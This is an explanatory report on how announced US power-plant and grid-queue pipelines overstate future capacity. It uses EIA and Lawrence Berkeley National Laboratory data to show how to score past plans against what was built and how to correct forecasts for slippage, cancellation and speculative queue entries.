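# Forecasting from planned infrastructure: how far announced project schedules slip, and how to correct for it

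## What a project pipeline contains and what its dates mean

A project pipeline is a list of projects that are planned or under construction. Governments, grid operators, research groups and data companies keep such lists for power plants, factories, data centers and other things that take years to build. Forecasters add up the entries to estimate how much capacity a country or an industry will have in some future year. The method is common because developers know things about their own projects that a trend line doesn't show. But an entry records an intention, and its date is usually the developer's own estimate.

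Power plants in the United States are a good first case because the record is unusually complete. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, asks developers what they plan to build and when. In February 2026, EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) reported that developers planned to add 86 gigawatts (GW) during the year. They had added 53 GW in 2025, the most in any year since 2002. A forecaster has to decide whether to use the planned 86 GW as the estimate for 2026.

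The actual total will probably be below 86 GW. Developers had planned 64 GW for 2025, according to EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity will come from solar* (2025), published in August of that year. To make a more specific forecast, a forecaster has to know what the megawatts measure, what the dates refer to, and how much capacity reaches the grid without ever having been on the list.

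### Capacity

A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), and both units measure a rate of output, not an amount of electricity. Pipelines usually list nameplate capacity, which is a generator's maximum potential output. In *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, Taylor and Reolfi (2026) count about 285 GW of nameplate capacity planned or under construction in the United States in mid-2026, but warn that this capacity is not guaranteed to reach the grid.

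Two lists can give different capacity figures for the same plant. EIA collects net summer and net winter capacity as well as nameplate capacity. For existing solar plants, it also collects the direct-current rating of the panels, which is normally higher than the plant's alternating-current output. For a battery, megawatts measure how fast it can discharge, and megawatt-hours measure how much energy it can store.

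Plants with the same capacity can also generate different amounts of electricity. Solar panels produce nothing at night, and many gas plants run for only a few days or weeks a year. After adjusting for how much each kind of plant runs, Taylor and Reolfi find that planned gas is comparable to planned solar and wind, although clean power and storage make up most of the total nameplate capacity.

### Stages, and what "operating" means

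A project passes through five stages: announced, permitted, financed, under construction and operating. The stages differ in how much the owners would lose by abandoning the project. If they have only announced it, they face some embarrassment. Once they have permits, they also lose what they spent on fees and studies, and often a claim on land. The potential loss rises most at the final investment decision, when the owners commit the money to build. After that they have contracts to honor, and quitting becomes expensive.

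The lists record these stages unevenly. The table shows EIA's codes next to the labels used by Global Energy Monitor, a research organization that tracks energy projects worldwide.

| Stage | What marks it | EIA status code | Global Energy Monitor label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | A public plan; approvals not yet in hand | P (approvals not initiated), L (approvals pending) | Announced; pre-construction once the developer seeks permits, land or financing |
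| Permitted | Regulatory approvals received | T | Pre-construction |
| Financed | Final investment decision | None | None |
| Under construction | Work on site | U, V; TS once construction is complete | Construction |
| Operating | Start of commercial operation | OP | Operating |

Neither scheme has a label for the final investment decision, the most informative commitment, so the status column doesn't show whether a permitted plant has its funding. To find out, a forecaster must look for a company statement or wait for construction to start.

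EIA divides its construction codes at 50 percent complete, but it measures completion by the share of construction time elapsed up to the planned start of operation, not by physical progress. A plant six months into a one-year build would therefore go from half complete to a quarter complete if its developer delayed the start by a year. Sources also differ on what counts as construction. EIA may class a plant as not yet under construction while site preparation is under way, whereas Global Energy Monitor's *Global Coal Plant Tracker methodology* treats site preparation as part of construction.

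"Operating" can mean first power, the start of commercial operation, the opening of one phase, or the completion of the full site. South Fork Wind, a 130-MW project off New York, was due in 2023, and EIA later reported a due date of March 2024. When EIA reviewed offshore wind later that spring, the project was still awaiting commercial operation. Two people can assign the same plant to different years if one counts first power and the other counts commercial operation.

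Projects built in phases cause a similar problem, because one phase can be operating while another is still planned. According to EIA, the first phase of the Bellefield solar and storage farm in California began operating in December 2025, with 500 MW of panels and 500 MW of batteries. Bellefield 2, with another 500 MW of batteries, was listed for 2026. EIA tells developers to give each installation phase of a new wind or solar project its own identifier. Forecasters would do well to do the same, especially for a factory or data center campus that opens one building at a time.

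### Dates and vintages

An announced date is the date on which a developer says a project will start operating, as recorded at a stated time. The time of the record matters because developers change their dates. Vineyard Wind 1, an 800-MW wind farm off Massachusetts, was on EIA's list for 2024. A year later Utility Dive, a trade publication, quoted EIA as expecting it in 2025. In February 2026 it was on the list for 2026, and it started up in the first half of that year. Adding the three yearly plans together would count the wind farm three times, as 2,400 MW of planned capacity.

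The remedy is to use a single vintage, which is the pipeline as it stood on one past date, before later revisions. The horizon is the time between the vintage and the year being forecast, and slippage is how long after its announced date a project starts operating. EIA asks developers for an original start date, which never changes after the first report, and a current one, which they may revise. It also archives every monthly list since July 2015. These old lists are useful because EIA corrects its estimates in later months without acknowledgment or explanation, according to its *Preliminary Monthly Electric Generator Inventory* (2026).

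### What can happen to a planned project

A planned project can start early, on time or late, and it can start smaller than planned. The developer can also cancel it, or it can drop off the list without any announcement.

At the end of 2016, developers planned to start 25.1 GW of capacity in 2017. According to EIA (2018), 19.7 GW of that started on schedule, about 5.3 GW slipped into 2018 or later, and developers cancelled very little. Another 410 MW started earlier than planned. The tally seems to be by calendar year, so a plant due in March that started in October would still count as on schedule.

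Shrinkage is easier to miss, because a plant that opens at two-thirds of its planned size still looks like a success in a count of projects. A fair score therefore compares the megawatts planned with the megawatts built. On an older edition of EIA's monthly form, developers could revise a project's capacity, status and date, and tick a box for the reason (financial, permitting, equipment or other).

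The end of a project is hardest to date when the developer drops it without an announcement. Global Energy Monitor classes a project as shelved after two years without action and as cancelled after four years without progress. In one of its trackers, it marks such cases as "inferred" to separate them from cancellations that a developer has announced. An abandoned project's capacity may therefore still be counted in a total for years. Many removals can also happen at once. The *Vulcan Analytical Summary* from SynMax, a company that sells energy data, describes one month in which more than 5.5 GW left the EIA list. Cancelled projects can also be revived. EIA asks whether a newly proposed generator belongs to a site previously reported as cancelled or indefinitely postponed, which suggests that revivals happen often enough to track.

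### The additions identity

All of these movements fit into one piece of bookkeeping. For any year and any vintage:

Additions in the year = planned capacity arriving on time + carry-over + projects arriving early + unlisted additions.

Carry-over is capacity that was due in an earlier year and arrives in the year being forecast. Unlisted additions are capacity that gets built but was not in the vintage, including the extra capacity when a plant opens larger than planned.

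In 2017, 19.7 GW of capacity came online on time, 0.4 GW came online early, and 0.8 GW was unlisted, most of it solar, for a total of about 20.9 GW. The vintage had planned 25.1 GW for that year. The on-time share, which is the share of planned capacity that operates by its announced date, was 78% (19.7 out of 25.1). The realisation ratio, which divides all capacity added in the year, including early and unlisted additions, by the capacity planned for that year, was 83% (20.9 out of 25.1).

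The sizes of the terms depend on the horizon. There was surely some carry-over into 2017, but a vintage from the end of 2016 doesn't show it, because plants that missed 2016 had already received new dates in 2017 and were included in the 25.1 GW. In a 2013 vintage, the same plants would count as carry-over or, if nobody had yet proposed them, as unlisted additions.

EIA's list of planned plants misses some capacity that later gets built, partly because of how EIA compiles it. Developers report coal and nuclear plants up to ten years ahead but all other plants only up to five, and a solar farm can go from proposal to operation in less than five years. EIA found that more than 10 GW that came online from 2014 through 2017 had not been in the 2013 reports. Some plants are never listed as planned. SynMax's *January 2026 Generation Update* (2026) calls them "ghost plants" and counts nearly 850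 MW that entered the list in one month already operating, most of it since 2025. These late entries can raise a year's total additions after the year has ended.

Under the identity, additions equal the planned total only if carry-over, early arrivals and unlisted additions together offset the capacity that arrives late, is smaller than planned or is never built. The 86 GW planned for 2026 already includes the plants delayed from 2025, such as Vineyard Wind 1, so only early and unlisted capacity can offset the shortfall. In 2017 those two sources added 1.2 GW, while 5.4 GW failed to arrive on schedule. Applying that year's realisation ratio to 86 GW would give about 72 GW. One year is weak evidence, and 72 GW may be too high, because solar, batteries, onshore wind and gas had together added only about 28 GW by the end of June, based on figures in Climate Solutions News' *Solar and Batteries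 Dominate the 368 US Power Plants Built This Year* (2026).

### Who compiles the list

A pipeline's reliability depends a good deal on how projects get onto it and whether anyone has a reason to remove them.

| Type of pipeline | Who reports | Compulsory? | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government survey | The plant's operator or planned operator | Yes | Staff time |
| Interconnection queue | The developer, by applying to the grid operator | No, but a plant needs a connection | Application fees and study deposits, which vary by operator |
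| Research database | Researchers, from public records and news | No | None |
| Commercial tracker | Company analysts, often starting from government data | No | None |
| Press release | The developer | No | None beyond publicity |

EIA's survey is mandatory. According to the form, failure to comply may bring fines and civil penalties, and knowingly making false statements to a federal agency is a crime. But the law requires developers only to report their plans, not to carry them out, and EIA states that the capacities on its monthly list are not meant to be commitments. EIA estimates that the annual form takes 16 hours of work, which comes to roughly $1,500 a year at the $94.99 an hour used in a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. The notice lists no other expected cost, so a developer with a doubtful project has little financial reason to withdraw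 it.

An interconnection queue, the list of projects that have asked a grid operator for a connection, charges a fee for entry. But a developer may find it worthwhile to apply for several sites and build on only one, so a paid application does not necessarily mean the developer plans to build there. Research databases cover countries that have no public survey, but they require less evidence. Global Energy Monitor, for example, will list a project as announced based on a media release. It also leaves out small plants, with a general threshold of 20 MW for solar, compared with 1 MW for EIA.

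Commercial trackers can differ widely from the official list. S&P Global expected 56 GW of new solar capacity in 2024, while Industrial Info Resources (2024) reported an EIA figure of just over 36 GW. Developers built 30.8 GW. Some of the gap between the S&P and EIA figures may come from what each counts. Agreement between a tracker and EIA is weak confirmation, because the two may not be independent. SynMax's monthly summaries are analyses of the EIA list, and Cleanview, another data company, uses EIA's status codes in its own product. Press releases are the least reliable source, because nobody has to issue a second one when the date slips.

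### Three different questions

People ask whether a developer will build a project, when, and how much capacity will arrive from all sources in a given year. They often answer one of these questions with evidence about another.

The completion share is the share of planned capacity that is ever built, however late, so it doesn't measure delay. Annual cancellation figures are a poor guide to it because cancellations accumulate. Taylor and Reolfi report that developers cancelled 4.7% of planned clean capacity and 2.9% of planned fossil capacity during 2025. At 4.7% a year, developers would cancel 21% of the original capacity within five years. Losses can be much larger over a longer period and in a harder market. Carbon Brief reports, using Global Energy Monitor's data, that of the coal plants in development worldwide in 2015, developers had cancelled 55% and completed a third about a decade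 later.

The on-time share and the realisation ratio can also differ widely. Suppose developers plan 10 GW for 2027 and 10 GW for 2028, finish every project exactly one year late, and build nothing unlisted. Judged by the list from the end of 2026, the completion share is 100% and the on-time share is zero. The realisation ratio for 2028 is still 100%, because the 10 GW delayed from 2027 arrives that year. If the plan for 2028 were 15 GW instead, the same 10 GW would arrive and the ratio would fall to 67%, although developers would be no slower. The list from the end of 2027 would overstate 2028 even more. It would show 25 GW for that year, of which only 40% would arrive, because it would include both the delayed 10 GW and the 15 GW that developers had not yet postponed.

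## Scoring past plans against what was built

A forecaster can compare an old list of planned projects with what developers went on to build, and use the result to discount the current list. For American power plants, the one-year record is fairly consistent. In most of the recent cases, developers added a little over four-fifths of the capacity they had planned. There is less evidence for longer periods, over which developers can also build more than they planned.

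### The procedure

1. Freeze a vintage. Save the list as it stood on one date, with each project's capacity, stage and announced date, and don't correct it afterwards, even where later news shows that an entry was wrong.
2. Look up every project from the vintage in a later list. Record whether it started by its announced date, started late, was cancelled or is still unbuilt, and how many megawatts it started with.
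3. Go through everything that started in the year being scored and pick out what the vintage had placed in another year or did not contain. This gives the early arrivals, the carry-over and the unlisted additions.
4. Compute the on-time share, the completion share and the realisation ratio, each time dividing by the capacity that the vintage had planned for that year.

The matching in steps 2 and 3 takes most of the effort. It is feasible for the United States because EIA publishes data on individual generating units from its annual and monthly surveys (EIA, *The share of solar generation with co-located battery storage is increasing*, 2026). However, a developer may rename a project or split it into phases. If the scorer misses the connection, they will wrongly record the original project as unbuilt and the completed plant as missing from the plans, counting one project as two errors.

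Calculating the realisation ratio requires only the planned total and the total built, without matching individual projects. Most published comparisons therefore use this ratio, which can't show whether individual projects kept to their dates.

### The 2017 plan by technology

EIA did match projects for 2017, when the on-time share was 78% and the realisation ratio was 83%. It also gave figures by technology. The table's row for other types is calculated by subtraction, so it includes the rounding errors of the other rows.

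| Technology | Due in 2017 (GW) | Started in 2017 (GW) | Delayed (GW) | On-time share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas | 10.1 | 7.5 | 2.6 | 74% |
| Onshore wind | 6.9 | 5.9 | 0.8 | 86% |
| Utility-scale solar | 5.1 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 76% |
| Other types | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.7 | about 80% |
| All types | 25.1 | 19.7 | 5.3 | 78% |

Combined-cycle gas plants, which use their waste heat to drive a second turbine, accounted for half of the delayed capacity. Solar was almost as prone to delay, with a quarter of its planned capacity missing the year, but developers also started 660 MW of solar that had not been on the list. This brought solar additions to at least 4.6 GW, or 89% of the plan, so a forecast of total solar additions based on the plan would have been off by about a tenth.

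Because the data end in December 2017, they only show that the completion share for this vintage is between 78%, if developers never finished any of the delayed plants, and about 99%, if they finished all of them. The upper figure is so high because developers had cancelled very little (155 MW of wind, for instance). Finding the actual share would require checking later lists for the delayed 5.3 GW.

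### One-year plans since then

The next table puts 2017 beside the other plans that can be scored about one year ahead.

| Date of the plan | What it covers | Planned (GW) | Built (GW) | Realisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2013 | All types, 2014 | about 20 | about 20 | 99% to 101% |
| End of 2016 | All types, 2017 | 25.1 | 20.9 | 83% |
| January 2024 | Solar, 2024 | 36 | 31 | 86% |
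| Early 2025 | All types, 2025 | 63 | 53 | 84% |
| End of September 2025 | Renewables and batteries, next 12 months | 67.8 | 55.9 | 82% |

The 2024 figures come from EIA's *Fewer U.S. solar projects are reporting delays in their expected online date* (2025). It explains that additions tend to fall short of the plan made at the start of the year because developers may not anticipate a delay or how long it will last. The 2025 plan is the one Renewables Now reported.

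For the last row, Greentech Lead's *Solar and Battery Storage Drive U.S. Power Sector Growth in 2025* gives the planned increase. It uses EIA data through September 2025, from the same release that Energy Central's *Over the Past Year, U.S. Solar-Generated Electricity Grew 29%* describes. The outcome is the sum of the changes in solar, battery and wind capacity over the 12 months to September 2026, as reported in Voltgrid News' *EIA* (2026). Developers had planned 32 GW of solar for those 12 months and added 27.6 GW, or 86%, a slightly higher share than for the three technologies combined.

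Four of the five ratios lie between 82% and 86%, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the last two periods overlap by three months and solar dominates the last three plans. The total built in 2014 almost matched the one-year plan, with a difference of 200 MW by EIA's figures, but early and unlisted plants may have offset late ones.

The last row uses net figures, meaning additions minus retirements. This makes little difference for solar, wind and batteries, because owners retire so little of that capacity, but it matters a great deal for gas. In the same EIA release, gas capacity was due to grow by 3.8 GW over the 12 months. It grew by 5.8 GW, which would be a realisation ratio of 150%. Postponed closures could push the ratio above 100% even if developers added no more gas capacity than planned. By mid-2025, owners had delayed or cancelled more than 3.6 GW of the retirements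 planned for that year, according to EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity* (2025). A forecaster should score additions and retirements separately.

The plan for 2025 was no more accurate in June than at the start of the year. It was about 63 GW at the start of the year and 64 GW in June, but developers built 53 GW. They had built 22.3 GW by June, according to Inside Climate News' *Solar and Batteries Lead US Power Plant Additions by a Lot*, which left about 42 GW due in the second half. They built about 31 GW in that half, or 74% of the amount due. Solar did slightly worse, with 15 GW built out of the 21 GW planned for the second half.

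Something similar happened in 2024. By the end of March, developers had added about 6 GW of solar and planned another 30 GW by December, according to EIA's *U.S. electric power sector reported fewer delays for new solar capacity projects* (2024). The 36 GW total was unchanged from January and about 5 GW more than was built that year. Developers often reschedule projects that miss a spring date for autumn, so the total for the year doesn't fall until there are no months left to move projects into.

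### The 2026 plan so far

Halfway through 2026, progress on the year's 86 GW plan varied widely by technology. The table compares EIA's breakdown of the plan with the capacity that Inside Climate News' *So Much Solar* counted from EIA data for January to June. The wind figure adds the 800 MW of Vineyard Wind 1 to the onshore total.

| Technology | Planned for 2026 (GW) | Built by end of June (GW) | Share of plan |
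|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43.4 | 11.5 | 26% |
| Batteries | 24.0 | 8.2 | 34% |
| Wind | 11.8 | 6.3 | 53% |
| Gas | 6.3 | 2.7 | 43% |
| All types | 86 | about 29 | 33% |

*Solar and storage still dominate US power plant construction* (McCarthy, 2026) puts solar, storage and wind at 90% of what developers built in those six months, which agrees with the table. Developers had built a third of the year's plan by the end of June, which isn't alarming in itself because they finish more in the second half of the year. In 2025 they had built 35% of the plan by that point and 84% by the end of the year. Solar is more concerning, because developers built slightly less of it than in the first half of 2025, although the plan called for 60% more over the full year.

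Battery capacity has kept growing since June but remains behind plan. According to EIA's *Battery storage capacity averaged 70% growth over the last three years* (2026), the country had 43.6 GW of batteries at the end of 2025, and operators planned to add 14 GW in the second half of 2026. Voltgrid News reports a total of 55.7 GW at the end of September. Capacity therefore grew by about 12 GW in nine months, half of what was planned for the year. Operators would have to add roughly 10 GW in the last three months to meet the second-half plan, though the two totals use slightly different measures of capacity.

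EIA doesn't expect developers to meet the solar plan. In November, EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecast that solar capacity would rise from 152 GW to 183 GW during 2026. That increase of 31 GW would be 71% of the plan. The expected wind increase of 10 GW would be 85% of the wind plan. Both percentages may be slightly too high, because the outlook also shows solar growing by 29 GW in 2025, when EIA counted 27.2 GW of new plants.

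Lewis (2026), in *EIA*, reports that renewables and batteries were due to add 82.7 GW in the year after July 2026, up from the 12-month total of 67.8 GW planned in September 2025. Some of this capacity is new and some is rescheduled from earlier plans, but the total doesn't show how much of each. Rolling totals like this are easy to quote but rarely checked against what was built, because a new one replaces each of them a month later.

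### Longer horizons

The list from the end of 2013 was nearly perfect for 2014 but much less accurate for later years. By the end of 2017, more than 10 GW of capacity that wasn't on the list had come online, about half of what is added in a typical year. EIA attributes notable differences in wind and solar to changes in subsidies, faster installation and falling costs, none of which developers could have fully reported in 2013.

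The same list was too optimistic about nuclear power. The second reactor at Watts Bar in Tennessee was due in 2015 and came online in June 2016. Two more reactors at Vogtle in Georgia and two at Virgil C. Summer in South Carolina were due in 2017, but when EIA reviewed the list in 2018, all four had been delayed indefinitely. The 2013 list therefore overstated nuclear additions and left out solar and wind farms that were later built. These errors can offset each other in the total if they are similar in size, but the forecast of the fuel mix will still be wrong.

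A more recent comparison is solar in 2025, for which there are two sets of plans. In March 2024, developers planned to add 26 GW in 2025, most of it still in permitting. By June 2025, the total had risen to 33 GW, including 12 GW already built. Developers ended up adding 27.2 GW, about 1 GW more than the older plans and about 6 GW less than the newer ones.

The March 2024 list's omissions nearly cancelled out, so its accuracy is a poor reason for forecasters to prefer old lists. It didn't yet show the solar farms that would slip from 2024 into 2025, or those that developers had not yet reported. It also didn't show the delays that would push other projects out of 2025. By June 2025 the list included most of the extra projects, but many of the delays were still to come. A correction estimated at one horizon can therefore be badly wrong at another. Raising every solar plan by 5% because of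 the March 2024 result would have made the June 2025 forecast worse.

### Counting projects or counting capacity

Plant counts and capacity can give very different pictures of what was built. Of the 368 plants that started in the first half of 2026, only 9, or 2%, were onshore wind, but they supplied 19% of the capacity. Two-thirds of that onshore wind capacity came from SunZia, a 3,650-MW development in New Mexico listed as two plants. Illinois led the country with 36 new solar projects, but they were small, and the state barely made the top ten by capacity.

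If SunZia had started in July instead of the spring, the number of plants completed in the half-year would have fallen by about 0.5%, and the capacity by about 13%. Someone forecasting capacity needs the second figure, but a capacity-weighted score can depend on very few projects. Three developments (SunZia, Vineyard Wind 1 and the 715-MW Revolution Wind off Rhode Island) account for 44% of all the wind capacity planned for 2026, so that year's realisation ratio for wind will be a poor guide to a year without such large projects. Reporting the number of projects next to the megawatts helps readers see how much evidence there is.

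### Monthly reports of delay

EIA regularly publishes the share of planned solar capacity whose developers have reported a delay. It averaged 23% in 2022, with a peak of 33% in December, and 19% in 2023. It was 25% in the third quarter of 2024 and 20% in the third quarter of 2025. Because the share counts reported delays, a figure of 20% does not mean that a fifth of solar capacity ends up late and the rest arrives on time.

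The share of planned capacity reported as delayed can understate how much of the capacity due in a given period is late. In the first half of 2022, about 20% of planned solar capacity was delayed, according to EIA's *Utility-scale solar projects report delays* (2022), yet developers brought only 4.2 GW online, less than half of what they had planned for those six months. The 20% is a share of more than the capacity due in that period. Delays averaged 4.4 GW a month, which implies a base of about 22 GW, more than developers planned to install in all of 2022. Much of that capacity wasn't due for months, so its developers had little reason yet to report a delay.

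The monthly share of capacity reporting a delay also doesn't show how much capacity is ever delayed, because the same projects can report delays repeatedly. Suppose projects totaling 20% of capacity report a delay every month. If they are always the same projects, the other 80% of capacity has no reported delays. If the delays fall at random each month, only about 7% of capacity gets through a year without one (0.8 multiplied by itself 12 times). Distinguishing between these cases requires project-level records.

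A reported delay may also leave the year's total unchanged. In June 2022, 1.9 GW of the delayed solar capacity under construction was still due that year, while 1.7 GW had moved to 2023. EIA found in 2025 that much of the delayed capacity was in late construction or testing, and that these delays typically last only a month or two. A delay that short changes the annual total only if the plant was due near the end of the year.

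So the monthly share is better used as a sign of changing conditions than as a correction factor, and even then with some caution, because it fell between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025 but solar's shortfall did not. Developers built about 5 GW less solar in 2024 than they had planned as of March 2024, and about 6 GW less in 2025 than they had planned as of June 2025.

### Overwritten dates and missing projects

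Many databases keep only the newest date for each project. EIA says its monthly inventory holds "the latest information", and to measure delays it had to compile figures from many separate monthly reports. If punctuality is scored from the newest file alone, almost every project will appear to have been on time, even the repeatedly postponed Vineyard Wind 1, because by the end the announced date has been changed to match the actual one.

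Past plans can be scored using old copies of the data files, and the right file depends on how far ahead the plans look. EIA's monthly survey covers new generators only if they are due within the next 12 months, so a test of five-year plans has to start from the annual files.

A related error is to leave out projects that developers dropped, which inflates the on-time share. If a list has 100 projects of equal size, and 60 start on time, 20 start late and 20 are dropped, the on-time share is 60%. Someone who starts from a later list of operating plants and looks up their old dates will find only 80 projects and calculate 75%. The procedure therefore begins with the vintage and keeps every entry in the denominator. An entry with no match should count as unbuilt once the scorer has checked for a new name, a new owner or a merger with a neighboring project.

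### Unfinished vintages

A recent vintage always includes projects whose outcome nobody knows yet. Statisticians call such data right-censored because observation stops before the event being studied, here the project's opening, has happened. A project that is unbuilt today may open next year or never, so it is a mistake either to count it as a failure or to leave it out.

Censoring can produce a trend where none exists. Suppose that every year 80% of planned capacity arrives on time, 15% arrives a year late and 5% is never built. At the end of 2025, 95% of the capacity due in 2023 and in 2024 would be complete, but only 80% of the capacity due in 2025. Developers would seem to have got worse. A fair comparison uses projects at equal ages, for example the share of capacity completed by one year after the announced date, counting only projects whose date is at least a year old.

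Average slippage has the opposite problem, because it usually covers only projects that have finished. In 2018, Watts Bar was the only reactor on the 2013 list whose final delay was known, and that delay was modest. The two at Vogtle did not start operating until 2023 and 2024. An average taken in 2018 would have left out the longest delays because they were so long. A scorer can partly correct for this by counting an unfinished project's delay so far as a minimum and stating how much capacity is still unresolved.

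### Why annual cancellation rates understate the losses

Cancellations take the longest to show up in a score. For example, Taylor and Reolfi calculated cancellation rates for 2025 for the Environmental Defense Fund, a US environmental group. They found that developers canceled 2.9% of the fossil power capacity planned at the start of the year (1.5 GW of 51.6 GW) and 4.7% of the clean power capacity (13.1 GW of 281.7 GW). Their brief counts batteries as clean power, but not nuclear.

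These rates are low partly because they are measured against all listed capacity, including plants due in the 2030s. Most of that capacity could neither open nor fail within one year. Developers built roughly 48 GW of solar, batteries and wind in 2025, so around 220 GW of the clean capacity planned in January was still waiting in December and could still be cancelled in later years. Of the clean capacity that was either built or cancelled in 2025, about a fifth was cancelled (13 GW out of some 61 GW). An annual cancellation rate of 4.7% would produce a similar share, 21%, over five years. The fossil rate would produce 14% over the same period.

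The same caution applies to EIA's statement that developers cancel less than 1% of planned solar capacity in a typical month. A rate of 1% a month would remove 11% of the capacity in a year.

Neither method gives a true completion share. Both assume that conditions stay as they were in 2025, but conditions have been changing. Clean cancellations have risen since 2022, while fossil cancellations dropped in 2024 and have stayed low. The low fossil rate may also reflect how new the projects are. Fossil announcements have been increasing since 2022, so many of the proposed plants may not yet have faced a final investment decision or the shortage of gas turbines. Learning what share of them developers eventually build will require following the 2025 list for most of a decade, as researchers have done with interconnection queues, where the losses are far larger.

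## The record of grid queues and large power plants

By the end of 2025, developers had built 13% of the new generating and storage capacity that they had asked to connect to the US transmission grid between 2000 and 2020. They had withdrawn 75%, and the other 12% was still undecided. The American Public Power Association reports these figures from the 2026 edition of "Queued Up", an annual study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

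Developers often join a queue before they have decided whether to build, and most queue entries never become plants. The owners of a half-finished reactor, by contrast, have already spent billions of dollars. Most large reactors and dams that reach construction do get finished, but often years late. A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that the 0.13 multiplier applies to every pipeline.

### How "Queued Up" follows a request

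A developer who wants to connect a plant files a request with the local grid operator or utility. The operator then studies what new equipment the grid would need and how much of the cost the developer should pay. If the developer accepts, the two sign an interconnection agreement, which the plant needs before it can connect. Developers can withdraw at any point.

The laboratory works with Interconnection.fyi, a company that tracks queues. For the 2025 edition of *Queued Up*, Rand, Manderlink and colleagues (2025) collected more than 80 files from 56 grid operators and utilities, which together cover about 97% of US generating capacity. They classified each request as active, suspended, withdrawn or operational. To estimate the completion share, they checked the end-of-2024 status of requests filed from 2000 through 2019. They left out newer requests because many had not had time to succeed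 or fail.

Operators give no withdrawal date for about half of the withdrawn requests and no start date for about a quarter of the operating plants. The figures on how long projects take are therefore less reliable than the completion share, which depends only on each request's final status.

Developers had completed 19% of the older requests but only 13% of the capacity, because large projects fail more often than small ones. The table breaks this down by technology. Its rows may not add to 100% because of rounding.

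| Technology | Capacity built | Capacity withdrawn | Capacity undecided | Requests built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydropower | 30% | 61% | 9% | 45% |
| Nuclear | 21% | 74% | 5% | 58% |
| Gas | 17% | 82% | 2% | 30% |
| Wind | 15% | 79% | 6% | 20% |
| Solar | 9% | 72% | 19% | 13% |
| Solar with batteries | 9% | 51% | 40% | 9% |
| Batteries alone | 5% | 63% | 32% | 8% |

Gas seems to have about twice the completion rate of solar so far, but a fifth of the solar capacity is still undecided, while nearly all the old gas requests have been settled. If developers finish half of that solar capacity, the gap in capacity will disappear. An earlier study by the laboratory found a similar difference for requests made from 2000 to 2018, with developers completing 32% of gas projects and 14% of solar projects, according to PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from 'inefficient' US grid queues* (2025).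 For nuclear, developers completed most of the requests but little of the capacity, probably because many of the successful requests were for small increases in output at existing reactors.

Completion rates vary as much by region as by technology. Developers completed 22% of the requested capacity in ERCOT, the grid that serves most of Texas, and 18% in New England, but only 8% or 9% in New York, California, the Southeast and the rest of the West. ERCOT lets plants connect without waiting for upgrades to the wider network and cuts their output when lines are crowded, which probably raises its completion rate. Rand and colleagues point out that the rate also depends on how many developers apply. A region that attracts more applicants could build as much as another and still have a much lower completion rate.

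Developers withdraw many projects even after signing an interconnection agreement. Of the capacity covered by agreements signed from 2000 through 2021, they had built 42% and withdrawn 43% by the end of 2024. If they build all the rest, the completed share will reach 57%. The sample overrepresents Texas and the Midwest, where grid operators keep better records of dates.

### Longer waits

The median plant that opened in 2024 took 55 months to go from request to operation, up from 36 months for plants that opened in 2015 and 22 months for those that opened in 2008. The 2026 edition puts the figure above five years. More than half of the 2024 sample came from ERCOT, where projects move faster, so 55 months is probably too low for the whole country.

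Much of the added time seems to come after the interconnection agreement is signed. The median gap between signing and opening rose by 16 months, from 19 in 2015 to 35 in 2024, while the median for the whole process rose by 19 months. The comparison is rough because the two medians come from different sets of plants, and the one for the later phase covers only 1,161 of them. In California, where the gap has been especially long, Rand and colleagues mostly blame problems outside the queue, which faster studies won't fix: finding a buyer for the power, getting permits and waiting for transmission lines.

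The proposed start dates in the queues are plainly unrealistic, although none of these figures measures slippage. At the end of 2024, the queues held 1,400 GW with a proposed start before 2028, more than the whole US fleet of about 1,320 GW. Developers added 53 GW in 2025. Even if they added 86 GW in each of the next two years, the three-year total would be 225 GW, or 16% of what the queue dates implied. Developers gave those dates in their original requests, which may be years old.

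### Why a cheap place in the queue invites speculation

A developer usually can't tell what a connection will cost until the grid operator has studied it. One site may need only a short line, and another may need a new substation. When requests are cheap, it makes sense to file them for several sites and see which would cost the least to connect.

Suppose a developer wants one 200-MW solar farm and files requests for five sites. It builds on the cheapest and withdraws the other four. The completion share is 20%, although the developer built everything it meant to build. A forecaster who treats the other 800 MW as failed power plants will underestimate how often developers finish what they plan and overestimate how much of the queue they plan to build.

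Speculative requests also slow down serious ones. An operator's study of one plant depends on which other plants it expects to connect nearby, so a late withdrawal can force the operator to redo the study. Among the 2024 withdrawals whose stage Rand and colleagues knew, more than a third came during or after the final study. Long waits give developers another reason to speculate. If a connection takes four years, it makes sense to apply before securing land or finding a customer, and under a first-come, first-served rule an early place in the queue is valuable in itself.

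### What the reforms changed

In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates most US transmission, adopted Order 2023, which changed how operators handle requests to connect to the grid. The rules took effect in most regions the following year. Operators now study requests in groups and give priority to projects that are ready. Developers must put down larger deposits, which they can lose. They must also control 90% of the land they need when they apply and all of it by the final study. Transmission providers face penalties for late studies.

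Some operators went further. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest, introduced an automatic penalty for projects that withdraw from the queue. PJM, which covers an area from New Jersey to Chicago, stopped reviewing new requests in 2022 and worked through its backlog until 2026.

Developers withdrew more than 700 GW from U.S. interconnection queues in 2024 and more than 750 GW in 2025. The 2025 withdrawals equaled about a third of the capacity active at the start of that year. Zhang and Talley (2026), in *733 GW Withdrew from U.S. Interconnection Queues in 2025*, count slightly less and argue that the new rules have made a "shotgun approach" to applications too expensive. Active capacity in PJM's queue fell from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026, according to S&P Global (2026).

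Stricter queue rules can't fully explain the withdrawals. Withdrawals peaked in the second half of 2025, which Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* partly attributes to changes in US tax law and to large groups of projects in the central states reaching a decision point. Stricter rules that apply to every technology also wouldn't explain why, during 2025, active solar, wind and battery capacity each fell by 16% to 19% while gas rose by 86%.

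The decline in queued capacity may be ending. In the first half of 2026, developers withdrew 245 GW of projects from the queues and added 224 GW, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). In PJM alone, 715 new projects with more than 200 GW of capacity qualified for the first round of studies under the new process.

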